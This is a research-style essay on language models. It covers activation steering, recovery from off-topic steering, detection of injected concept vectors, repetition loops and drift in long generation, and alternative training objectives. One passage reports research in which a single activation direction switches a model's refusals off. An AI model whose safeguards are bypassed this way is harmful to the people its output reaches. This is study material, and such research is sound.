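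The program steers the text by having the model write several candidate sentences, scoring each with a probe, keeping the best and repeating. The model writes every candidate by itself, which limits how far the text can depart from its usual distribution. If a sentence has probability *p* and the program draws *k* candidates, the chance that the sentence is among them is at most *kp*, so selection can make it at most *k* times more likely. With eight candidates, the model's log loss on the selected text is therefore at most 3 bits per sentence higher than that of a predictor that matches the selection process exactly. Adding a vector to the activations has no comparable limit. In the sea example, a strength of 4 made "wave" 740 times more likely at a single token.

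The method shifted all six behaviours in every model tested. Perplexity rose in 9 of 12 cases with vectors and in 1 of 12 with sentence selection. The one model used for this comparison was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with vectors at the greatest strength that left fewer than 10% of answers malformed. Vectors had a stronger effect on some behaviours. Selection takes more computation, because the program discards most of what the model writes, and it can't produce a behaviour that none of the candidates leads towards. But in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, vectors broke nearly all the outputs for three behaviours that selection could still shift.

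### Recovering from an irrelevant push

Most steered models stay off topic while the steering continues, but one sometimes returned to the topic. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) gave five models 38 practical questions, such as how to organise a closet. (This is a different group from the McKenzie and colleagues of the inverse scaling contest.) During each answer, they added the direction of an unrelated sparse autoencoder feature to the model's activations. They excluded features that the question would naturally activate and favoured those for concrete subjects, which are easier to recognise as off topic.

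In one trial, Llama-3.3-70B was asked how to calculate probability while being steered towards a feature for body positions. It first gave an explanation based on standing, sitting and lying down. Then it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability much better, apart from a stray reference to Snell's law in optics. A second language model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

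Such recoveries were rare. Llama-3.3-70B openly restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 trials, and in 3.8% of all trials its last attempt scored higher than its first. The rate was below 1% in the other four models, a smaller Llama and three versions of Google's Gemma 2. None of the five models restarted in 7,892 trials without steering. Because only Llama-3.3-70B exceeded 1%, the comparison can't show whether size, design or training made the difference. These figures exclude trials in which a model returned to the question without saying so. The researchers tried a scoring method for these silent recoveries but dropped it because it often flagged recoveries that a human reader didn't find.

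The result doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders. Directions taken from random Wikipedia articles produced a rate of 3.6%. On at least 90% of responses, four other language models agreed with the original judge about whether there had been a restart. However, the researchers picked the layer to steer in Llama-3.3-70B partly because recoveries were easier to interpret there. They also applied a mild penalty on repeated tokens, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would stop repeating itself without one.

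The recovery rate depended heavily on how strongly the activations were changed. In the main experiment, the researchers adjusted the strength for each feature until first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. In a separate run, they applied the same ten strengths to every feature. The recovery rate in that run peaked at 1.0%, at a strength slightly below the typical one in the main experiment. Weaker changes left little to recover from, and stronger ones reduced the text to repetition. The peak was lower than the main experiment's 3.8% because any single strength was too high for some features and too low for others.

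Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 31.7% of trials and recovered in 14.8% when the prompt included one more sentence, which told it to stop and return to the question if it noticed that it was straying. About half of its restarts still led to a better answer, so the instruction made it restart much more often without making each restart more likely to succeed.

Fine-tuning had a similarly mixed effect. The researchers fine-tuned the small Llama on invented answers that each contained an off-topic passage, an admission of the mistake and a new attempt. They applied log loss only from the admission onwards, to avoid training the model to go off topic. As the number of these examples increased, the model restarted more often under steering, but the share of restarts that helped stayed about the same.

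### Whether recovery is more than continuation

The model's earlier words are part of its input, so it may restart its answer because the text contains an obvious mistake, without detecting the change to its activations. After a question about probability and a paragraph about lying down, a correction is a plausible next sentence for an assistant.

To test this, McKenzie and colleagues copied the first 500 to 2,000 characters of answers that steering had pushed off topic and had the same model continue them without steering. The model restarted in 7.0–13.5% of these trials, compared with 2–3% when it answered the same questions under steering. About 95% of its restarts improved the answer, compared with about 50% under steering. A visible mistake can therefore cause a restart without steering, and steering makes the model less likely both to restart and to improve its answer when it does.

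The text alone may not explain why the model then stays on topic while the steering continues. A second control compared three continuations, all written under steering, for each of 447 recoveries.

| Text before the steered continuation | Average relevance score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| On-topic text written without steering, as long as the corrected passage | 30.4 |
| The model's own restart | 54.5 |

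Having on-topic text to continue accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The researchers suggest that the correction itself may be a better guide than ordinary on-topic text, or that making it may activate other internal processes. The difference may also come from how the cases were selected. Those in the last row are recoveries, chosen because the second attempt had gone better than the first, while the continuations in the other two rows weren't chosen this way. A fairer comparison would cut the text just after "Wait, I made a mistake!", generate new continuations under steering and count the failures too.

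The researchers also looked for features involved in recovery. They paired some answers with the right questions and others with the wrong ones, and found 26 features whose activity differed between the two groups. Setting these to zero during steering reduced recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. Setting random features with similar activity to zero gave 4.2%, within the margin of error of the original rate. The 26 features therefore seem to contribute, but most recoveries happened without them. About half of the features were no more active on mismatched answers than on matched ones, so together they don't form a simple detector of off-topic text. A check on 20 new questions was too small to settle much, with recoveries falling from about 12 to 9 in roughly 240 trials per condition.

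### Detecting an injected vector

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the experimenter told Claude models that a thought might have been injected, added a concept's vector to their activations and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. Without an injection, the released models made no false reports in 100 trials. In successful trials, the model reported the injection immediately, before the vector had influenced its text, so it could not have inferred the injection from reading that text. Much of the further detail in these reports may be invented, according to the paper.

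A model could also say "yes" because the injected vector makes it more agreeable. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), small open models asked about an injected thought were more inclined to say "Yes" when there was one. But injection raised the score for "Yes" just as much on unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. The increase in agreeableness accounted for the whole effect in all 40 combinations of layer and strength. It may not explain the results for Claude, which is much larger.

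*Latent Introspection* (2026) separates detection from the model's own writing in another way. The experimenters inject a concept earlier in the conversation and stop injecting it before Qwen2.5-Coder-32B writes anything, so the model has no steered words of its own to read. They found that models can detect these injections.

Noticing an injection and naming its content are separate abilities. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested 821 concepts on a Qwen and a Llama model and scored detection and naming separately. It concludes that detection doesn't depend on the content of the injection. Its detection rates exclude garbled and off-topic replies, which became more common at high strengths, so they overstate how often a model gives a usable report under strong injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) mostly used the layer and strength that gave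 Gemma3-27B its highest success rate over 500 concepts, so its results are also a best case.

Training can make models much more reliable at detecting injected vectors. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to do this and tested them on concepts they hadn't trained on. The best model detected 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of the concepts, with no false alarms. Yet the trained models were easier to steer than the originals on tests of factual answers and safety. The researchers also found that the trained networks gradually rotate many different vectors towards one shared direction, which would let a model report an injection without cancelling it.

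### Topic, style or objective

In the simplified network, steering multiplies each token's probability by an exponential. The ideal result of reinforcement learning, described earlier, has the same form, with a reward in place of *M*. Steering towards the sea therefore amounts to rewarding each token for how typical it is of writing about the sea. This reward doesn't depend on whether the whole passage persuades anyone or achieves anything, so for concepts like this, it is more accurate to say that steering changes the topic or style.

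The off-topic answers from Llama-3.3-70B fit that description. When researchers pushed the model's activations towards body positions, its text was still best described as an attempt to answer the question, but it explained probability in terms of standing and lying.

Steering towards a disposition can change more. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* cites work by Arditi and colleagues (2024), in which a single direction switched a model's refusals on or off. When a model explains how to do something harmful instead of refusing, its user gets a different result, so the model's effective objective has changed, at least for that request. Sentence selection can produce the same kind of change using only sentences the model wrote without steering, so the alternative behaviour was already within its ordinary range.

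Multiple-choice tests are weaker evidence, because a model can pick the option describing a desire for wealth without pursuing wealth. Tan and colleagues also found that a vector's effect could depend on whether that option was labelled "A" or "B". A better test would steer a model towards wealth while it runs a simulated shop in which the profitable decision changes from week to week. A model that had acquired an aim in the stronger sense would adjust its decisions to stay profitable, while one that had changed only in style would talk more about money but run the shop as before.

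Steering also gives some evidence about whether a network aims to predict text. A network with that aim in the stronger sense might use its later layers to cancel the steering and restore accurate probabilities. Steering raised log loss in all the models that Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested, so any cancelling was incomplete. McKenzie and colleagues cite Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), who found that steering becomes less effective in larger models. That could be a sign of cancelling, but a network without that aim could also absorb a disturbance if many of its parts carry the same information.

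A network's failure to cancel the push isn't strong evidence against such an aim either. As noted earlier, steering almost surely produces activations that no prompt could. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* adds that even if someone designs a vector to reproduce a prompt's activations exactly at one token, the steered activations almost surely diverge from the prompt's at the next. Training therefore gave the network no practice at correcting these disturbances. It might predict as well as it can in every state it normally enters and still have no way to respond to steering.

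## Repetition, drift and recovery in long generated text

Steering puts a network into internal states that training never produced, and generating a long text might do so more gradually. During training with teacher forcing, the model predicts each token from text that people wrote. A thousand tokens into an answer, it is predicting mostly from its own text, and an early mistake could make later predictions worse. Researchers call the harm that this mismatch between training and generation might cause "exposure bias."

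### Searching for the likeliest text

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large generate 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens, each continuing the opening of a web page. They compared sampling with greedy decoding and with beam search, which extends several partial texts at once and keeps only the most probable ones at each step. They counted a passage as a loop if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. The last column of the table shows GPT-2's average log loss on each kind of text, converted from their figures into bits.

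| Text | Passages ending in a loop | Log loss per token (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.28% | 3.63 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 0.58 |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 28.94% | 0.57 |
| Top-k sampling, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 1.80 |
| Top-p sampling, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 3.71 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.22% | 4.51 |

Wider beam searches produced fewer loops, but largely because they produced shorter texts. When the search tracked 64 or more partial texts, GPT-2 tended to end the text immediately. Each added token can only lower a text's probability, so the most likely continuation may be an empty one.

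GPT-2's loops came from the search for likely text, which the people running the model had added. In the last row, where text was sampled from the model's own probabilities at temperature 1, GPT-2 looped no more often than people do, and its text was less predictable than theirs. The loops are therefore weak evidence that the model itself is biased toward predictable text, even though a loop is about as predictable as text can be.

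Human text was far from the most probable text under GPT-2. Holtzman and colleagues conjectured that this gap is a property of language, because people avoid stating the obvious. They also doubted that larger models with the same training loss would solve the problem, since word-by-word prediction would force them to favour bland language. People may well avoid stating the obvious, but the gap would exist even if they didn't. In the tea example, the most likely sequence of a hundred words is "cup" every time, although nobody is avoiding the obvious. The argument about larger models is weaker, because next-token probabilities can express any distribution over whole texts, including one in which informative sentences are common.

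Sampling at temperature 1 led to drift instead of loops. One passage about stranded whales moved on to seabirds and a migrating "umidauda", a word GPT-2 invented. Samples from a perfect predictor would have the same average loss as human text, so the samples' extra 0.88 bits per token reflects GPT-2's errors. Holtzman and colleagues blame the tail of the distribution, where tens of thousands of unlikely tokens together get too much probability. If that excess were 1% at each step, a 200-token passage would have an 87% chance of containing at least one of these unlikely tokens, and the model would then have to continue from it. They introduced top-p sampling to cut off this tail.

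### Repeated words in single predictions

Language models favor repeated tokens even when their input is human text, and exposure bias can't explain that. In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) gave a transformer real passages and found that the token it ranked first had already appeared in the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the actual next token. When the model wrote its own continuations by greedy decoding, 43% of short word sequences were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. They concluded that log loss is a primary cause of the repetition and proposed unlikelihood training, which adds a penalty for repeated tokens.

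The 62% figure is weaker evidence against log loss than it seems, because a perfect predictor could show the same gap. Suppose "the" has appeared recently, and the next word is "the" 30% of the time and otherwise one of seventy words that haven't appeared yet, each with a probability of 1%. A perfect predictor's first choice is then always a repeat, while the actual next word is a repeat only 30% of the time. A fairer test would add up the probabilities the model gives to all the recent words and compare that total with 49%.

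### Whether errors compound

Welleck and colleagues also argue that any imperfection in next-token prediction causes errors to accumulate, and that training on log loss doesn't address this. Simple arithmetic makes this look serious. If a model makes an error on 0.1% of tokens, the chance that it writes 1,000 tokens without one is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. For 10,000 tokens, it is about 1 in 22,000.

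This calculation assumes that errors are independent. If they came in clusters of ten on average, the same error rate would leave about 90% of 1,000-token texts free of errors. But an error can also make further errors more likely, which raises the overall error rate.

The conclusion that long texts must be bad also depends on the model never recovering from an error. Suppose instead that after an error, the model has a fixed chance at each token of returning to sound text. The table shows how likely the text is to be damaged at a given point if the error rate is 0.1% per token.

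| Chance of recovery per token | At token 100 | At token 1,000 | At token 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 9.1% | 43% | 50% |
| 1% | 6.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

If the model has any chance of recovering, the damage levels off. Even a 1% chance of recovery at each token, which means a bad stretch lasts about 100 tokens, keeps more than nine-tenths of a very long text sound.

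Which row applies depends on the task. The 37% figure is a fair estimate for long multiplication, where a wrong digit early on spoils the answer unless the model goes back and corrects it. In a story, a wrong word rarely spoils the ending. Often it isn't clear what counts as an error, because a token can differ from the one a human author chose and still be a good choice.

### Continuing from corrupted text

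In *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) studied how well a model recovers, using a transformer they had trained on Wikipedia. They gave it the opening of an article followed by about 100 tokens, which were either the article's real continuation, the model's own continuation, the real continuation with its words shuffled, or words drawn at random from the vocabulary. The model then continued the text by sampling from its full distribution.

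The samples that followed the model's own text looked no worse than those that followed the real article. The model also handled shuffled text. One shuffled passage, from an article about an air force officer named Frank Headlam, ended with "against West April July". The model closed an open bracket and wrote that a wing commander had "replaced Headlam in October 1942". After random words, it still wrote recognisable English, though in one sentence it wrote that a politician died of "mild cancer of the left foot".

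He and colleagues scored the next 20 tokens with several automatic measures of quality and diversity, including BLEU, which counts short word sequences that also occur in a set of reference texts. Scores after real text were at most about 1% higher than scores after the model's own text, and the gap stayed about that small as the preceding text grew from 20 to 100 tokens. If errors had been compounding, the gap should have grown. Corrupting the preceding text had a larger effect. BLEU scores were 6–10% higher after intact text than after shuffled text, and about 10% higher than after text with 30% of its tokens replaced by random ones.

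A second measure compared the model's next-word probabilities with the true ones. Nobody knows the true probabilities for human text, so the researchers used one trained model as the source and trained a smaller model on its output. The smaller model's probabilities were only 1–3% further from the source's after its own text than after the source's text, but almost 90% further after shuffled text.

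To test for recovery, He and colleagues had the model generate more text after the shuffled passage before they scored its output. The shortfall declined strongly as this interval grew. They do not report a complete return to normal, but the trend is enough to reject the assumption that a model never recovers.

As a check, human raters also scored passages from 0 to 5. Average quality ratings differed by no more than 0.04 between text that followed a real passage and text that followed a passage written by the model. Ratings for consistency with the preceding text differed by about 0.12.

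He and colleagues suggest that a model's own text does so little harm to its predictions because the model tends to write the kinds of text after which it predicts well. A model predicts best after the kinds of text that were common in training, and log loss also trains it to write those kinds most often.

The experiment has limits. He et al. acknowledge that a model which ignored the preceding text when choosing each word would pass their tests, since its earlier output could not affect its later words. The experiment also sampled from the full distribution, which avoids the loops that greedy decoding produces. And 100 tokens is very short by current standards, since reasoning models can write tens of thousands.

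### When nonsense is the best forecast

He et al. treat a return to ordinary prose after scrambled words as recovery. But predicting that return is correct only if ordinary prose usually follows scrambled words in the training data. Wikipedia contains very few scrambled pages, so a model trained only on Wikipedia has little basis for predicting more scrambling. The web as a whole also contains keyword spam, damaged files and experimental poetry, where more scrambled words may follow.

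Suppose that 90% of web pages that open with a hundred scrambled words continue with more of the same. As with the random letters earlier, log loss would then train a base model to continue scrambled words with more scrambled words. A model that assigns a probability of 0.9 to more scrambling has an average loss of 0.47 bits, while one that assigns 0.9 to ordinary prose has an average loss of 3.00 bits.

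The same thing can happen when the nonsense is the model's own. Suppose an imperfect model, sampling at temperature 1, picks a word that no careful author would use. The text now looks like the work of a careless author, so an accurate prediction of what follows includes more careless writing. Under teacher forcing, every earlier token came from the author, so training never taught the model to discount an odd word as its own mistake. Text can therefore drift even if every prediction after the first mistake is accurate.

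Post-training should make a model less likely to follow nonsense with more nonsense. Developers fine-tune assistants on conversations in which the reply makes sense whatever the user has typed, so an assistant is likely to answer a scrambled message by asking what the user meant. A base model hasn't learned to separate the message from the reply in this way. Assistants and base models may differ less when the nonsense is in the model's own unfinished reply, because good example replies seldom contain a garbled passage followed by a recovery.

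This is an inference from the training material, and it can't be tested on He and colleagues' model, which had no post-training. In the steering experiments, Llama-3.3-70B sometimes restarted its answer when it had to continue its own off-topic text without steering. This is a hint, but the experiments included no base model for comparison. A direct test would give a base model and its post-trained version the same scrambled passage, once as the user's message and once as the start of the reply, and measure how much probability each model assigns to further scrambling.

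### Loops in reasoning models

Loops became less severe as models grew and instruction data improved, but they returned with models that write out long chains of reasoning. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open reasoning models problems from a high-school competition. They counted an answer as looping if the same run of 30 words or tokens appeared at least 20 times.

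With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers looped in 76% of its answers, and a 32-billion-parameter version looped in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B, which was trained on QwQ-32B's answers, looped in 30% of its own, while QwQ-32B looped in only 4%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of hard problems and 13% of easy ones.

A student model that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more often than its teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to imperfect learning. In one answer, OpenThinker3-1.5B, using greedy decoding, kept restating how to form a two-letter word. The researchers gave QwQ-32B the same text up to the start of the final loop. It also used greedy decoding but continued solving the problem, so the text didn't force a loop on a model that could find the next step.

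They show how log loss can turn a difficult step into a loop. Suppose the teacher moves forward 70% of the time and starts again 30% of the time, and the student can't tell which of five possible steps forward is right. The student minimizes its loss by giving each of the five steps a probability of 14% and starting again a probability of 30%. When sampled at temperature 1, it starts again 30% of the time, as the teacher does. At temperature 0.5 it starts again 48% of the time, and with greedy decoding it always does. Lowering the temperature had the same effect in the guessing game, where it favored one likely token over many less likely ones.

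A higher temperature breaks a repetition loop but gives the model no information about which step is right. In one version of a path-finding task, a small transformer's answers averaged 67.4 tokens at temperature 1, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner.

Another version of the task gives evidence on whether errors are independent. The model had to choose evenly among five routes and try again whenever it reached a dead end. Its probabilities were only slightly uneven, but it ranked the same route first at consecutive choices 80% of the time. With greedy decoding, it kept returning to the same dead ends and reached the goal in only 44% of cases, compared with about 99% when it sampled. The second-ranked route also stayed the same 60% of the time. Greedy decoding never picks that route, so the model can't have been simply copying its own earlier choices.

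Once a loop begins, each repetition makes another more likely. Holtzman and colleagues found this effect in GPT-2, even for most phrases of randomly chosen words. Pipis and colleagues reproduced it by making one training example in 1,000 an endless loop. The table applies Bayes' rule to their proportions, assuming a model restarts every time in a looping example and 30% of the time in an ordinary one.

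| Restarts in a row so far | Odds that the example is a loop | Probability of another restart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 30.1% |
| 3 | 1 to 27 | 32.5% |
| 6 | 1.4 to 1 | 70.5% |
| 10 | 170 to 1 | 99.6% |

An accurate predictor would behave this way. After ten restarts, another restart is by far the most likely continuation, just as a page of nonsense is most likely to be followed by more nonsense.

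*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) compared models at different stages of training. It tested them on 700 problems of kinds that tend to cause loops, such as long division and the Tower of Hanoi, and counted repeated numbers and repeated statements separately.

| Model | Repeated numbers | Repeated statements |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base | 20.6% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 18.9% | 10.4% |
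| Qwen3-14B, base | 20.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| Gemma-2-27B, base | 13.5% | 2.1% |
| Gemma-2-27B, instruction-tuned | 25.0% | 0.0% |

The effect of post-training on loops therefore varies. In these pairs, reasoning models repeated statements much more often than base models did, while instruction tuning removed Gemma's few repeated statements but nearly doubled its repeated numbers. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two closed models from 2025, looped in only 5–7% of cases, but they ran with their default sampling settings, so the comparison is inexact.

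Duan and colleagues found no clear relation between looping and model size, which seems to conflict with the results from Pipis and colleagues. The conflict is smaller when models are compared within the same family. Among the Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the looping rate fell from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 50% at 32 billion, while the Qwen3 reasoning models stayed near 30% at every size.

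Models usually restated the same ideas in different words before they began repeating statements word for word. Words such as "But" and "Wait", which often introduce a new attempt, were unusually frequent just before the loop. When the loop began, the entropy of the next-token distribution fell almost to zero. Starting again lets a reasoning model recover from a mistake, but it is also the easy step that a stuck model repeats. In the one pair of models that Pipis and colleagues could compare, light reinforcement learning on the model's own answers left the rate of looping about the same, although such training might be expected to reduce it.

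### How a network copies its own text

Some of the mechanisms behind loops are useful on ordinary text. An induction head is a part of the attention mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever came after it. If an article has mentioned a Wing Commander Marais, "Marais" is a good guess the next time "Wing Commander" appears. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a theory in which these heads come to outweigh the rest of the network in determining token scores during a loop. It also reports work on "repetition neurons", which detect a repeated pattern in the middle layers and promote copying in the top layers.

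The same circuit may not cause every loop. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) compared loops that arise after natural text with repetition that the prompt sets up, and found that different mechanisms sustain the two. Attention heads also contributed differently to the first few repetitions than to later ones.

Other researchers look for the cause in the training text. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, found a strong correlation between repetition in the training data and repetition in the output. Looping fell considerably when they blocked some of the model's attention to repeated words during training. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) contrasts this explanation with the one based on copying circuits, but also cites evidence that connects them, since the amount of repetition in the training text affects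 whether induction heads form at all. Copying lowers the log loss on repetitive text, so training on such text builds the circuits that later sustain a loop. The paper cautions that the causal experiments each covered only a few models with a single training recipe.

Induction heads also help a model learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, so disabling them to prevent loops could make the model worse at this. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) studies this trade-off.

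## Training with a different loss

Nearly every model discussed so far was trained with log loss, so comparing them can show the effects of size, text or later training, but not of the loss. The most direct way to test a loss's effect is to change the loss and keep the text and network the same. Few experiments do exactly this, since many also change the text or the network, and most use small networks.

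Next-token training also combines log loss, which scores the network's predictions, with teacher forcing, which shows the network the real text so far. Researchers can change either one without changing the other. The best-known evidence against next-token training concerns teacher forcing.

### A path-finding task

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a task with an easy solution that next-token training fails to teach. Each problem is a graph in which several paths of equal length lead from one start node. The prompt lists the graph's connections in random order, then gives the start node and a goal, the last node on one of the paths. The network has to write out the path from the start to the goal.

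Suppose the start is 12 and the two paths are 12→7→31→5 and 12→20→3→44. The prompt lists 31→5, 12→20, 7→31, 3→44, 12→7 and 20→3, and gives 5 as the goal. The only hard step is choosing 7 over 20 after the start. A person can do this by working backwards from 5 to 31, then to 7, then to 12.

Under teacher forcing, the network can predict most of the answer without working backwards. When it predicts 31, its input already includes the correct 7, so it only has to find the connection that begins with 7. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the network has learned the shortcut, only the first choice still requires working out the whole path. The network then has to learn several steps from one right-or-wrong signal, with no partial credit for getting most of them right.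 If there were ten candidate operations for each of four steps, only one of the 10,000 combinations would work.

They trained three networks on 200,000 graphs of a fixed shape and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. The networks were a small transformer with random initial parameters, a pre-trained transformer (GPT-2 Large), and a recurrent network without attention (Mamba). All three found the right path about as often as guessing would. The table gives their accuracy when each path had five nodes, including the start.

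| Number of paths | Guessing | Small transformer | GPT-2 Large | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 49.8% | 48.9% | 48.5% |
| 5 | 20% | 19.1% | 19.4% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 10% | 8.1% | 10.3% | 9.3% |

To check that the networks had learned the shortcut, the researchers gave them a randomly chosen first node. On these graphs, the networks followed that node's path to its end at least 95% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. Accumulating errors can't explain the failure, because the small transformer stayed accurate even on paths of 40 nodes when it was given the correct first node.

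### Hiding the answer during training

Bachmann and Nagarajan then tried "teacherless" training, which replaces the answer's real tokens in the input with identical dummy tokens. The network has to use the prompt alone to predict every node on the path, so it can't use the shortcut. When each path had five nodes, GPT-2 Large now solved 99.9% of problems with two paths, 99.0% with five and 97.8% with ten. As it trained, it got the later nodes right first, which suggests it was learning to work back from the goal.

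The method often failed, though. GPT-2 Large scored zero on graphs with twenty paths and on graphs with two paths of twenty nodes. The small transformer succeeded only on the easiest graph, and Mamba didn't succeed on any. In most of the failures, the network couldn't fit its training examples.

Reversing the answers worked better. If the network writes the path from the goal back to the start, each node requires only one look-up. With this change and ordinary next-token training, all three networks scored above 96% on graphs with up to ten paths.

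These results aren't evidence against log loss as a scoring rule, because both remedies keep it. Teacherless training changes the network's input, and reversal changes only the order of the answer. Log loss also penalises the failure. On a new graph with two paths, a network that guesses has a loss of 1 bit on the first node, while one that traces the path has almost none. Training therefore left the failed networks far from the best possible predictor.

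### How general the failure is

Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, reproduced the failure with ten times as many graphs. None of the 11 runs succeeded for any number of paths from two to five. A network that had to output only the first node also failed, and Bachmann and Nagarajan got the same result with GPT-2 Large. The first node is therefore just as hard to learn without the shortcut. The shortcut lets the network predict the rest of the answer without finding the path, which leaves only the first node as a training signal, and that signal is too weak.

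Every run succeeded when the prompt gave the goal before the graph and kept each path's connections together and in order. But Frydenlund points out in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) that this arrangement creates another shortcut, because the first node always appears a fixed distance before the goal. The later experiments removed the fixed distance by mixing the connections of different paths while keeping each path's own connections in order. Networks could still learn the task on small graphs. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from reading a shuffled list from left to right.

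Other changes worked without tidying the list. In one, the prompt could name any node on the path as the goal, while the answer was still the whole path. Choosing the first step is trivial when the named node is next to the start, and each node further along requires tracing back one more step, so the network can learn the full procedure by extending shorter versions of it. The network learned the task on small graphs, even though the shortcut was still available and training used teacher forcing and log loss. Training on paths of different lengths also worked, as did masking or replacing some of the answer's earlier tokens.

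Frydenlund concludes that the original task is hard because its examples give the network no easier versions to build on. The results refute the claim that next-token training can't teach the task, but they don't show that it teaches the task well, because every method failed as the paths became longer or more numerous. Naming any node as the goal also worked in only 3 of 20 runs under conditions closer to Bachmann and Nagarajan's.

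Written reasoning removes the failure if the training examples show the right steps. Frydenlund trained small networks to write some working before the answer. They easily learned to write the path in reverse and then forwards. When the working could list the path's nodes in any order, only some runs succeeded, although reverse order was an obvious solution. When the working paired the first and last nodes of every path in the graph, 4 of 80 runs succeeded. The paper also cites Saparov and colleagues (2025), who found that networks trained to write out a systematic search still struggled with larger graphs.

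A large reasoning model might do better, because it could have learned from other problems to work backwards. In the example above, it could write 5, 31, 7, 12 before answering, and each step would be a simple look-up. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept that pre-training on worked path-finding problems could make the task solvable. The experiments with written working used small networks trained only on this task, so they can't show how a current reasoning model would do.

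Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same failure affects fiction. In their example, Bob betrays his friend Alex and later reveals that he was a double agent. The author has to plan the explanation before writing the betrayal. A network trained with teacher forcing is given the betrayal before it predicts the explanation. This makes the explanation easier to predict, so the network may never learn to plan one. They conjecture that such a model would write arbitrary twists and then improvise reasons for them.

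Nobody has tested this conjecture in the work discussed here, and there are reasons to doubt it. A large corpus contains stories and arguments of every length, including simple ones in which the explanation follows almost at once. These could serve as the easier versions that the path-finding task lacks. The experiments on rhyme also found some planning in large models, though usually over short distances. In large models, next-token training seems more likely to make learning inefficient than to prevent it. Bachmann and Nagarajan's test on three-digit addition fits this, since models could learn with either method but needed fewer examples with teacherless training.

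### Tasks that call for something new

The path-finding task has one correct answer. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces four tasks with many correct answers to test whether next-token training makes a network less original.

In the first task, a hidden graph links each of several parents to many children. Each training example lists two children and then the parent they share, and the network has to produce new examples. The researchers compare this to a riddle about what shoes spies wear, whose answer is "sneakers". The punchline comes last, but the writer has to think of it before choosing the shoes and the spies. In the second task, the network has to name three nodes that are all connected to one another in a hidden graph. In the other two, it writes a shuffled list of connections that would form a single circle or a single line when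 put in order.

The score is the share of outputs that are valid, absent from the training data and different from one another. A network that repeated one valid, new answer would therefore score close to zero.

The argument about the shortcut applies again. The natural way to produce a new example in the first task is to pick a parent and then two of its children, which requires knowing only each parent's children. Under teacher forcing, the network already has both children as input when it predicts the parent, so training does little to make it choose a parent in advance. It has to learn instead which children can follow which. If there are 10 parents with 100 children each, there are 99,000 ordered pairs of siblings, compared with 1,000 links between parents and children.

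The researchers fine-tuned Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on next-token prediction alone or on a mixture of next-token and teacherless training. The model trained on the mixture scored higher on all four tasks, and nearly five times higher on the two with hidden graphs, even at a learning rate chosen to suit next-token training. The model trained only on next-token prediction lost most of its points by reproducing training examples.

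The results for smaller networks are less clear. Teacherless training brought little or no benefit to a version of GPT-2 with 86 million parameters. A diffusion model of similar size, which starts with every token masked and fills them in over several steps, scored up to five times higher than GPT-2. The two models differ in both network and loss, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the higher score.

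Nagarajan and colleagues also tested GPT-2 models on two news summarisation datasets. Training the larger models to predict several tokens at once made their summaries slightly more varied at the same quality, though the difference was not always noticeable on the second dataset. The smaller models showed no such gain. The researchers expect the gap on the artificial tasks to narrow as training data increases, because a network with enough examples can learn the pairs of siblings directly. Large models train on far more text, but a particular kind of creative connection may still be rare in it.

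### Randomness before the first word

The same experiments also tested random strings, called seeds, as another source of variety. Each training example began with a seed, and the network received a new one each time it generated an answer. The networks produced varied, valid answers even with greedy decoding, which otherwise gives one output per prompt. Without seeds, Gemma scored almost zero, even with sampling at a higher temperature.

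Seeds may help because they let the network select a single idea before it outputs anything. Without a seed, the network has to compute probabilities that cover all the ideas it might use, then make the rest of the answer fit whichever token the program draws. Nagarajan and colleagues offer this as speculation and say they don't understand why arbitrary seeds work. With GPT-2, seeds gave an advantage on the two hidden-graph tasks only when the program used top-k sampling, which limits the variety of answers generated without seeds.

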